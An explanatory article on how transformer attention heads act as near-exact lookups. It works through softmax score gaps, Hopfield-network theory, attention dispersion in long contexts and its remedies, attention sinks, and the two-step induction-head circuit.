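# Sharp retrieval in the upper layers of transformers: attention heads as exact-match lookups

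## What does it mean for an attention head to look something up?

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. Large models contain thousands of heads, and researchers have found some that seem to work like a dictionary lookup. Such a head computes a query at one word and compares it with a key at each word so far. When one key matches, the head puts almost all of its weight on that word and passes on the value computed there. Judging whether a real head works this way requires knowing something about the parts around it.

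### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. Among open models, Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 8,192 numbers, while Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 tokens and embeddings of 5,376 numbers (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). At the output, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

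In between sits a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, with several heads side by side, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network), which transforms the vector at each position without reference to the others. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the layers below have added. (Real models also rescale the stream before each part reads it, a complication that matters little here.)

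Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector that a head writes in layer 3 is still there for a head in layer 20, unless something in between writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasure in neurons and heads that appear to clear out old information. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can use separate directions in the stream and never interact. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens this arrangement to an addressable memory. The stream at a given word soon carries information about other words too, so a key that a head computes there for a lookup may describe the word's neighbours, or its role in the sentence, rather than the word itself.

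MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, can also be read as lookups. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how Geva and colleagues treated an MLP's first weight matrix as keys that detect patterns and its second as the corresponding values. An MLP's keys and values are weights that stay the same across texts, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from the current text. Heads are also the only components that move information between positions.

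### The attention formula

At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors. The query specifies what sort of key should score highly, the key is what the position offers for matching, and the value is what the position passes on if the match succeeds. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, combined the three in one line:

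softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the positions, and d is the number of entries in a key. The first step in evaluating the formula is to take the dot product of each query with each key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is high when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

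Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that for large d the softmax would then give training almost no signal. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a word, they mean only that the word gets a large weight.

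A model that generates text from left to right must not use information from later positions, so a mask sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer, with keys of 64 numbers and a stream 512 numbers wide. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps each head's result back to the full width of the stream so that it can be added to the stream.

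Elhage and colleagues regrouped these four matrices into two pairs. The query and key matrices act only as a product, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices also act only as a product, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there into the residual stream. We can separate the two circuits by running a model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first pass and forcing the same patterns on the second. The QK circuits then have no effect on the second pass, and in a model without MLPs, the logits on that pass are a linear function of the tokens.

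The split also leads to a particular kind of mistake. Suppose one head attends from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and so raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". What the head copies from "keep" does not depend on which word it attends from, just as a dictionary entry does not depend on who looks it up. So the same head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in their one-layer models.

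### A lookup by hand

Suppose a head with two-dimensional keys attends over a text of four tokens, "apple pear plum fig". The query at the last position is (8, 0). Real values are vectors, but this example uses a single number per token for simplicity.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.35% | 10 |
| pear | (1, 0) | 8 | 5.66 | 99.3% | 20 |
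| plum | (−1, 0) | −8 | −5.66 | 0.001% | 30 |
| fig | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.35% | 40 |

The exponentials of the four scaled scores are 1, about 286, about 0.003 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights. The output is 20.03, which is so close to pear's value that, for practical purposes, the head has looked up "pear".

Now suppose a different text gives the same head the keys (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, −1) and (0, −2), with the query and values as before. The keys are all different, but only in the second coordinate, where the query is zero, so every score is zero and every token gets a weight of 25%. The output is 25, which is the average of the values but is not the value of any token.

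An intermediate case arises if we move only plum's key in the table to (0.9, 0.4), so that it resembles pear's. Plum's score is then only 10% lower than pear's, and the softmax gives pear 63% and plum 36%, for an output of 23.6. The sharpness of the lookup depends on the score gap, which is the difference between the best score and a competitor's before the softmax. Pear's gap over plum was 11.3 in the original table and is now 0.57. The gap needed for a sharp lookup depends on the number of competitors.

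### Where the dictionary comparison strains

Serret introduces attention using the example of a database that returns the value whose key equals the query. An attention head instead measures how similar the query is to each key. The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* places the head's output on a scale from exact lookup, with all the weight on one entry, to a plain average over all entries. Calling a head a lookup means claiming that it operates near the exact end of that scale, but its position can vary from one text to the next.

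A dictionary lookup can also return nothing, but a head always has to attend to something because its weights add up to one. Many heads seem to handle this with an attention sink, a position (usually the first token) that receives the weight when nothing matches. Ferrando and colleagues cite measurements on an earlier model, BERT, in which the sink tokens had unusually small value vectors. Attending to these tokens changes the residual stream very little, so the effect is close to returning nothing.

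All the heads in a layer run at once and their outputs are added together, so the residual stream receives the combined results of many lookups, if the heads are doing lookups at all. Most heads also seem to have more than one task. In a study of GPT-2 Small that Ferrando and colleagues review, only around a tenth of the heads appeared to do a single thing. Earlier work in the same review found that researchers could remove a sizeable fraction of a model's heads without much loss in performance. It is therefore risky to speak of the head that looks up a given answer, even where one head plainly contributes.

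### Sharp, exact and upper

The phrase "sharp retrieval in the upper layers" packs together three properties that need not occur together.

Attention is sharp when most of the weight falls on one position. The usual measures are the largest single weight, the entropy of the weights (zero when one position has all the weight, higher as the weight spreads), and the number of positions needed to reach 90% of the total. In the worked example, reaching 90% takes one position for the clean lookup, two when plum resembles pear, and four for the average.

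An attention head looks something up by exact match when its QK circuit gives high scores only to keys that carry the same token or identifier as the query, and low scores to keys that are merely similar. A single attention pattern cannot establish this. If "pear" gets 99% of the weight in a text where nothing else resembles a pear, the match may be exact or very loose. Adding a near-synonym to the text and checking whether it also receives weight can distinguish the two.

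"Upper" refers only to a layer's position. The upper layers are the second half of a model's layers (49 to 96 in GPT-3), and the final layers are the last quarter (73 to 96).

A head can have one of these properties without the others. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a two-layer model that attends mainly to the previous token. Its attention is fairly sharp, even though it is in the first layer and selects tokens by position rather than content. Conversely, a head that matches exactly will spread its weight if the matching token occurs five times in the text, because each occurrence gets the same score and so at most 20% of the attention.

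### Three behaviours that resemble lookups

Induction means continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given a sequence A B … A, the model predicts B, whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues traced this behavior to particular heads in small models. These heads worked even on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

In factual recall, a model completes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The answer isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from information stored in the weights during training. It is therefore less clear what a head would match or where the value would come from.

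Entity tracking means keeping track of what belongs to what. After "The coin is in the red box and the ring is in the blue box", the correct completion of "The blue box contains the" is "ring". The coin and the ring are both small objects in boxes, so a head that only located the right kind of word would do no better than chance. The contents of a box may also change later in the text.

### How researchers test for a mechanism

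An attention pattern records only where a head's weight went on one text. A head can give a position nearly all its weight and move almost nothing from it, as happens with attention sinks. Ferrando and colleagues describe copy suppression heads in GPT-2 Small, which attend to a word and then lower its logit, so a reader who saw only the pattern would get their effect backwards. The pattern also doesn't show how the match came about. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied depend entirely on another head in the layer below, which has already altered the keys they match against. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a component to learn what it contributes.

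The simplest way to interfere with a component is ablation, which removes its output and measures how much the prediction suffers. The crudest version replaces the output with zeros. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. The rest of the network receives an input unlike those it normally gets, and some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar input. Substituting the component's average output over many texts disrupts the network less. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Ferrando and colleagues call this self-repair, and it means that a small effect does not show that the component played no part in the prediction.

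Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, replaces a component's output on one text with its output on another. Suppose the clean prompt asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted one asks for the city of the Colosseum. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the direction of patching matters. Noising puts an output from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If "Paris" is no longer the top answer, the component was necessary for it. Denoising puts an output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, and if "Paris" now appears, the component was sufficient to restore it. Both results depend on the chosen pair of prompts. A component that does the same thing for both, such as detecting that the question is about a city, will look irrelevant no matter how much the model relies on it.

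Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, used this kind of exchange to test the roles of keys and values. They paired factual prompts with counterfactual ones of the same length and ran them through models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Until the model had produced its first token, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other prompt. To their surprise, swapping the values alone was enough to make models answer as if they had received the other prompt. This fits the idea that values carry the content, but it is weak evidence about any particular head because the swap did not single one out.

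Path patching changes a head's output only along a chosen route, whereas ordinary patching changes it for everything downstream. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), for instance, the route runs from earlier heads into the queries, keys or values of one later head. Path patching is perhaps the most informative test of the lookup account. If an earlier head matters through the later head's keys, it helps determine where the later head attends, and if it matters through the values, it supplies part of what the later head retrieves.

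Attention knockout cuts the link between two positions by setting the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for future tokens. If the prediction then fails, the model needed information to pass along that link. If the prediction is still correct, the information may have taken another route, for example by moving to a third position in a lower layer.

In a second experiment, Dinh and colleagues set the keys of selected words to zero and wrongly treated this as equivalent to no word attending to them. A zero key gives a score of zero, and e to the power of zero is one, so those words still receive some attention. In the table above, zeroing plum's key would raise its weight from 0.001% to 0.35%.

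A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as which box an object is in, from the residual stream at a given layer. It does not interfere with the model. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses the information. A probe may even learn the task by itself, so careful studies compare it with one trained on randomized labels. Researchers can follow up by erasing the direction that the probe found from the residual stream and running the model again. If the prediction does not change, the model was probably not relying on that direction.

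## When does softmax attention return a single value?

In the worked example, "pear" received 99.3% of the weight because it scored 5.66 higher than its nearest competitors. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same gap would give "pear" only about 22%, because the softmax divides by a sum over every token.

### The score gap

Suppose that, after the division by √d, the best key has score s and each of the other n − 1 keys has score s − Δ. The weight on the best key is e^s divided by e^s + (n − 1)e^(s−Δ). Dividing top and bottom by e^s gives

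p = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

For a weight of 90%, (n − 1)e^(−Δ) must equal 1/9, so Δ = ln(9(n − 1)). Other target weights change only the 9, which becomes 1 for a weight of 50% and 99 for 99%.

| Tokens in the text | Gap for 50% | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

The required gap grows slowly, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, but a fixed gap soon becomes too small as the text grows. A head with a gap of 9.1 puts 90% of its weight on the match when the text has 1,000 tokens, but only 8% when it has 100,000.

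In real text, competing keys have different scores, so the general formula replaces (n − 1)e^(−Δ) with the sum of e^(−Δᵢ) over all competitors, where Δᵢ is how far competitor i scores below the best key. One close competitor can then reduce the best key's weight more than a thousand distant ones. If 998 keys score 20 below the best key and one scores 1 below it, the best key gets 73% of the weight and the close competitor gets nearly all the rest.

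The weight p also limits how far the head's output can be from the matched value. Each competitor shifts the output by its weight times the difference between its value and the matched one. The competitors' weights add up to 1 − p, so the output is at most (1 − p)D from the matched value, where D is the largest distance between any two values. In the pear example, D is 30 and 1 − p is 0.7%, which gives a limit of 0.21. The actual error was 0.03, because "apple" lowered the output while "fig" raised it. With a weight of 90%, the output is only guaranteed to be within a tenth of D of the matched value. That may well be enough, since a model gives the right answer as long as the right token has the highest logit.

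### Attention as an associative memory

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, arrived at a very similar bound from the theory of associative memory. A Hopfield network, a design from 1982, stores a set of patterns and recovers a whole pattern from a partial or noisy version of it. The original network works with binary patterns and holds about 0.138 of them per dimension if small errors are acceptable, so 100 dimensions are enough for about 14 patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues allowed continuous values and chose a new energy function (the quantity that each update lowers). Their update rule is

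ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

Here ξ is the current state of the network, the columns of X are the stored patterns, and β, the inverse temperature, is a positive number that multiplies all the scores. If we treat the state as a query and the patterns as keys, and set β to 1/√d, the rule becomes the attention formula, except that the network returns a weighted average of the keys. Multiplying that average by another matrix gives a weighted average of values.

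How well the network recovers a pattern depends on the pattern's separation, S, which is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. In the worked example, pear's key had a separation of 1, which fell to 0.1 when plum's key moved next to it. The query was eight times as long as pear's key, so the raw score gaps were 8 and 0.8. Making the query longer has the same effect as raising β.

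Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update brings the state to within

2M(N − 1)e^(−β(S − 2rM))

of the stored pattern. N is the number of patterns and M is the length of the longest. The term r is small when the query starts near the pattern and the pattern lies near a fixed point, meaning a state that the update leaves unchanged. This is essentially the bound from the previous section. No two patterns can be more than 2M apart, and the remaining factors are an upper limit on 1 − p. What the theorem adds is a link between the score gap and the geometry of the keys. The error falls exponentially as the keys move apart, and one update is enough, which matters because a head makes only one.

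In this theory, the number of random patterns of equal length that the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. With the constants that Ramsauer and colleagues work out for 20 dimensions, the network is guaranteed to store about seven patterns, and this number roughly triples with every four further dimensions. However, real keys are not random, and related words tend to have related keys, so we can infer little from this capacity about how many similar items a trained head can keep apart.

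If the update runs repeatedly, the network settles in one of three kinds of state:

- When no pattern is well separated from the others, it settles near the average of all of them.
- When a few patterns resemble each other but are far from the rest, it settles near the average of that cluster.
- When one pattern is well separated, it settles near that pattern.

Only the last of these three outcomes works like a dictionary lookup. All three come from the same formula, so equating attention with a Hopfield update does not show that a given head performs a lookup. Ramsauer and colleagues sorted BERT's heads by these outcomes and found many that average.

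In *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, Ota and Taki (2026) studied how retrieval breaks down in a related network as the temperature rises. They found that it fails in jumps, as attention moves from one pattern to another, and not gradually.

### What the temperature can and cannot do

Raising β widens every score gap by the same factor. In the example where plum resembles pear, multiplying the scores by four would lift pear's weight from 63% to about 91%. Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, give an exact expression for how quickly attention sharpens:

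dH/dβ = −β Var(scores)

H is the entropy of the weights, and the variance counts each score in proportion to its current weight. The proof starts from the logarithm of each weight, which is β times its score minus log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials. The entropy is then log Z minus β times the weighted average score. When β changes, log Z changes at a rate equal to the average score, and the average score changes at a rate equal to the variance. The two terms with the average score cancel, so the entropy changes at a rate of −β times the variance.

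A variance is never negative, so raising β can only make attention sharper or leave it unchanged. Attention sharpens slowly near β = 0 because of the factor β, and slowly at very high β because one key already has nearly all the weight and the variance is almost zero. Most of the change happens in between. For random patterns of length 1, Alswaidan and Varner estimate that the transition occurs when β is around √d, and in a simulation with 16 patterns in 64 dimensions it was centered between about 5 and 10. The usual division by √d puts untrained heads close to this point. If the entries of queries and keys have variance 1, both vectors are about √d long, and the scaled scores are the same as those of unit vectors with β = √d. During training, a head can then move towards lookup or averaging by changing the size of its queries and keys.

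Increasing β cannot separate keys with exactly equal scores or change which key scores highest. If the wrong key scores highest, even by a small margin, a higher β gives it more of the attention weight.

### Why attention spreads out as texts grow

The required gap in the table grows as texts get longer, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a trained model cannot keep widening its gaps indefinitely. If every score in a head lies between fixed limits that are δ apart, the weight on any one token is at most e^δ/n and at least e^(−δ)/n. As n grows, every weight falls towards zero, including the weight on the correct key.

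The bound on the scores assumes that the model's input vectors come from a finite set, its layers are continuous functions with fixed weights, its temperature is constant and above zero, and its heads attend to the whole text. A finite set of inputs fits inside a bounded region, and continuous layers map bounded regions to bounded regions. Attention averages the value vectors, so its output stays within the region they span. The queries and keys therefore stay within a region that does not depend on the length of the text, and their dot products are bounded too. The theorem does not cover a head that attends only to the last few hundred tokens, because its n stops growing as the text gets longer.

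The length at which the problem starts depends on δ, so the theorem alone does not determine it. Veličković and colleagues fed a file of program code, about 4,000 tokens long, to two of Google's open Gemma models and measured the difference between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average was 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. No score gap can be larger than this spread, so putting the spread into the formula for p gives the most weight that a single token could receive.

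| Head | Spread of scores | Most weight possible on one of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, narrowest | 2.28 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 7% |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 8% |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | over 99.9% |

Putting 90% of the weight on one token at this length takes a gap of 10.5, so the heads with the widest spreads could pick out one token from the whole file, but a head with the average spread could not. A spread of 14.78 allows 90% on one token in texts of up to about 290,000 tokens, and a spread of 32.74 allows it at lengths far beyond any that models handle. These are best cases, in which every competitor has the lowest score in the text. Sharp lookup over long texts therefore seems possible for a minority of heads, though close competitors will usually prevent it at lengths well below those at which the theorem forces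 these heads to disperse.

Veličković and colleagues showed that the spread is at most proportional to the sizes of the query and key matrices (their largest singular values). Sharper attention therefore requires larger weights, which they argue encourage overfitting. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Its attention was sharp on small sets and close to uniform on the largest.

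They then lowered the temperature whenever the entropy was high, without retraining the network. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384 items. The gains were small because dispersion was only part of the problem. On large sets, the wrong item often had the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) separates the two failures. Reading only the highest-scoring item, which amounts to a temperature of zero, removes dispersion completely but cannot help when the scores themselves are wrong in their last digits. Gemma 2B, a language model, did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks when Veličković and colleagues used the adaptive temperature during fine-tuning as well as afterwards.

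### Scores that grow with the text

The required gap grows with log n, so an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by something that also grows with log n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at this rule by experiment. He let a small model learn a separate multiplier for every context length and found that the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. His method, SSMax, multiplies each score by s log n, where s is a number that each head learns. For large n, the weight on the best key becomes approximately

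1/(1 + n^(1−sΔ))

When Δ is greater than 1/s, the exponent is negative and attention gets sharper as the text grows. With s = 0.43, any gap above 2.3 is enough. For a gap of 5 in a text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary softmax gives the best key 13% of the weight, while SSMax gives it more than 99.9%.

Nakanishi trained models of 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The SSMax model remained fairly accurate at about ten times its training length, where the standard model failed. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of SSMax somewhat, because Nakanishi had also changed a position encoding setting in all the models without retraining them, and this change alone hurt the standard model even on short texts. Switching a model to SSMax after training helped less than training with it from the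 start.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a proof for a simplified model in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*. Each token's query, key and value are the same vector, and any two tokens have the same cosine similarity ρ. A token's score with itself therefore exceeds its score with any other token by β(1 − ρ). They set β to γ log n and let n grow. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), the weights become uniform and the tokens drift towards a common direction. If γ is above it, each token attends only to itself and the layer no longer moves any information. At the boundary, the score difference β(1 − ρ) equals ln n, the same value at which the formula for p gives 50%. Sharper attention is not always better, since a model also needs heads that combine information from many positions.

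Chen and colleagues list several models and methods that already used such scaling. Qwen, SWAN-GPT and SSMax use log n, and YaRN, a technique for extending a model's context, uses (log n)². Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why no single power of log n suits every model. Suppose N keys, including the best one, lie within a distance t of the best score. Their combined weight relative to the best key is at least N e^(−βt), so β has to be larger than (log N)/t to suppress them. The largest value of (log N)/t across all distances determines the β that a head needs. For example, β has to exceed 5.8 if 100,000 keys lie within 2 of the best score, but it has to exceed 23 if just ten lie within 0.1, however long the rest of the text is.

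Hayase and Karakida tested this on two models. On texts two to four times longer than its training window, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best when the multiplier grew as log n raised to a power of 2 to 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers, the best-fitting power was 0.5 or less. The spacing of the top scores predicted whether each model's power would be above or below 1. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) compatibly finds that the temperature at which the closest keys first stand out depends on how densely keys lie near the query, and hardly at all on the rest of the text. The rule Δ = ln(9(n − 1)) is therefore exact for evenly matched competitors but only a rough guide for real text.

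Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a question when all the candidate documents are in its context. With 10,000 documents from a collection of web searches, the model with ordinary attention named the right one 0.2% of the time. Scaling the attention scores with log n raised this to about 17%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search system built from the same base model. Yet the right document still received only 1.9% of the attention in layer 19, up from 0.18%. Some individual heads may have been much sharper, but the layer as a whole did not come close to returning a single document's value. A model can evidently retrieve the right item even when its attention is far from sharp.

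### Sparse weights and wider heads

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so enough irrelevant tokens together will take a noticeable share of the weight. A family of alternatives, α-entmax, does produce zeros. In its simplest version (α = 2), the function subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining weights add up to one. The highest-scoring key receives all the weight when its score is at least 1 above every other score, regardless of the number of tokens.

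*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) combines α-entmax with scaling that adapts to the length of the text. On a synthetic task in which the model recalls the item paired with a given cue, this method was 95.3% accurate at 1,000 times the training length. A 420-million-parameter language model trained on 2,000-token texts retrieved items from 16,000-token texts with 97.4% accuracy. Gollapudi and colleagues used a coarser form of sparsity, scoring all the documents at layer 16 and letting only the best 256 take part in attention from layer 17 on. This raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 18.8%. Both results support the view that irrelevant tokens dilute the match. Neither method helps if the correct key scores so low that it gets zero weight.

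Another approach is to give each head more dimensions. This makes keys easier to distinguish because more of them can be nearly at right angles to each other, which is also why the capacity of a Hopfield network grows with dimension. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with the same number of parameters but divided their attention into either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They scored the models on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, mostly retrieval, at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

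| Numbers per query, key and value | RULER score, 0.6B models | RULER score, 3B models |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 |

The widest heads were best at every length. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the smaller models' scores varied by roughly 4 to 8 points across three training runs and each larger model had only one run. The smaller model scored 37.8 when Tokui and colleagues widened only its queries and keys, but 31.3, no better than the narrow version, when they widened only its values. We would expect this if finding the right position is harder than copying its content.

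Sharper attention doesn't fully explain the benefit of wide heads, though. Heads of width 256 and 512 had similar average entropy despite the difference in their scores. The widest heads also still gained 7.4 points, while the narrowest gained nothing, when Tokui and colleagues froze all the attention matrices during the final stage of training on long texts. They suggest that wide heads make it easier for the embeddings and MLPs to adapt, which would mean part of the improvement comes from better inputs to the lookup.

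### Several matches, or none

When several keys tie for the best score and the others are far behind, the head returns the average of the tied keys' values. The tied group needs a smaller score gap over the other keys than a single key would. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ten tied keys together collect 90% of the weight with a gap of 6.8, compared with 9.1 for a single key.

Whether the average is useful depends on the values. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, attention is used to find the length of the shortest route between two towns by comparing 47 towns that might lie on the way. At a high temperature, the output is an average of 7.4 roads, which is not the length of any route. At zero temperature, five towns tie, but all five lie on routes of 6 roads, so the output is 6, the correct answer. A tie between equal values is harmless, but if the tied values were 20 and 40, the output would be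 30, which might not match anything in the text. With real value vectors, the damage can be smaller because the average of two vectors may raise the logits of both candidate tokens, leaving later layers to select one.

Hayase and Karakida found an exact tie for the top score in between 2.8% and 8.8% of the sets of scores they examined, where each set belonged to one query in one head. Softmax splits the weight between tied keys at any temperature, even zero. More often, repeated tokens have slightly different keys, because their residual streams contain information from different contexts. A high enough β will then put nearly all the weight on one of them, possibly because of a difference unrelated to the question.

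When no token matches the query, an attention sink with a value near zero keeps the head from returning an average of unrelated values. Suppose ordinary tokens score 0, the sink scores 12 and a true match scores 20, in a text of 1,000 tokens. The match takes more than 99.9% of the weight when it is present. Without it, the sink takes 99.4%, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The sink's score acts as a threshold that a key must exceed for the head to retrieve its value.

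Dispersion affects sinks too. With the same scores and no match in a text of 100,000 tokens, the sink would receive only 62% of the attention, and the rest would go to irrelevant tokens.

The measurements on BERT that Ferrando and colleagues cite do not show whether the value vectors are small in newer models. But a sink at the first token could work even with a sizeable value. The causal mask prevents the first token from receiving information from any other position, so its key and value are the same in every text that begins with that token. Attending to it would add a fixed vector to the residual stream, and later layers could learn to ignore that vector.

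Some models have a sink by design. In gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each head can assign weight to an extra slot that has no value vector, so weight on it adds nothing to the output. Gollapudi and colleagues added a similar slot to their retrieval model to see whether it would counteract dilution, but accuracy with 10,000 documents rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%. The slot makes a head's output smaller when attention is diffuse, but it cannot increase the right document's weight relative to the wrong ones.

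## How does an induction head find and copy an earlier match?

An induction head continues a sequence A B … A by attending to B and copying it. This is probably the best-understood lookup in language models. The head matches on A, but the token B itself contains no information about A, so an earlier head must first add a record of A to B's position.

### A lookup in two steps

Suppose a model reads the text "red cat blue dog red", with a start-of-text marker in front. In a lower layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV circuit copies the token there into a separate set of directions in the residual stream. The stream at "cat" now contains "cat" as the current token and "red" as the previous token.

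In a higher layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "red" from the token "red". It computes its keys from the directions the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at each position describes the token before it. Suppose a matching key scores 6 and every other key scores 0.

| Token | Previous token, as copied by the earlier head | Score for the query "red" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
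| start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.2% |
| red | start marker | 0 | 0.2% |
| cat | red | 6 | 98.8% |
| blue | cat | 0 | 0.2% |
| dog | blue | 0 | 0.2% |
| red | dog | 0 | 0.2% |

The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token at the attended position, "cat", which raises its logit. The QK circuit uses only A and the OV circuit uses only B, so the same head works for pairs that never occurred together in training.

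A single layer cannot do this because first-layer keys depend only on the token at each position and the position itself, so the key at "cat" contains no information about "red". A first-layer head could match "red" with the earlier "red", but it would then copy "red". It could also learn that "cat" often follows "red" in the training data, but that would not help with a new pair.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They replaced each key with a mixture of the key at that position and the key at the previous one:

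k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own α, and the function σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, B's key can contain A without an earlier head. One-layer models, which had barely benefited from long contexts, now improved sharply during training, and deeper models made the same improvement earlier than usual.

### K-composition and Q-composition

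Two heads use K-composition when the later head computes its keys from what the earlier head wrote. The circuit above is the standard example. Another version of the circuit uses Q-composition, in which the earlier head's output goes into the later head's query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes both versions side by side.

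In the Q-composition version, the first head attends from the second "red" to the matching earlier "red" and copies back its position (2, counting the start marker). The induction head turns this into a query for position 3, finds "cat" there and copies it. Because the first head has already matched the tokens, the later head can behave exactly like an induction head on every text while comparing only positions.

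Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this second version in GPT-2. Their own models could not use it because, unlike GPT-2, they do not add position information to the residual stream.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Elhage and colleagues had discovered the circuit in small models without MLPs, where they could read it from the weights. That is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. An induction head has to do two things on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice:

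- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The definition doesn't require any particular mechanism, so it covers both kinds of composition.

Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' ability to use long contexts, which they called in-context learning, jumped in the same window. They measured it as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. (The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.) The difference was under 0.15 before the window, rose to about 0.4, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically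 gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

The change was large enough to show up as a bump in the overall training curve. It also caused the errors we would expect from a lookup. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

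Induction heads almost certainly caused the jump in small models without MLPs, since removing them removed nearly all of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied mainly on the timing. They acknowledged that heads in different layers may first start to work together at this point in training, and that induction may be only one of several abilities that result.

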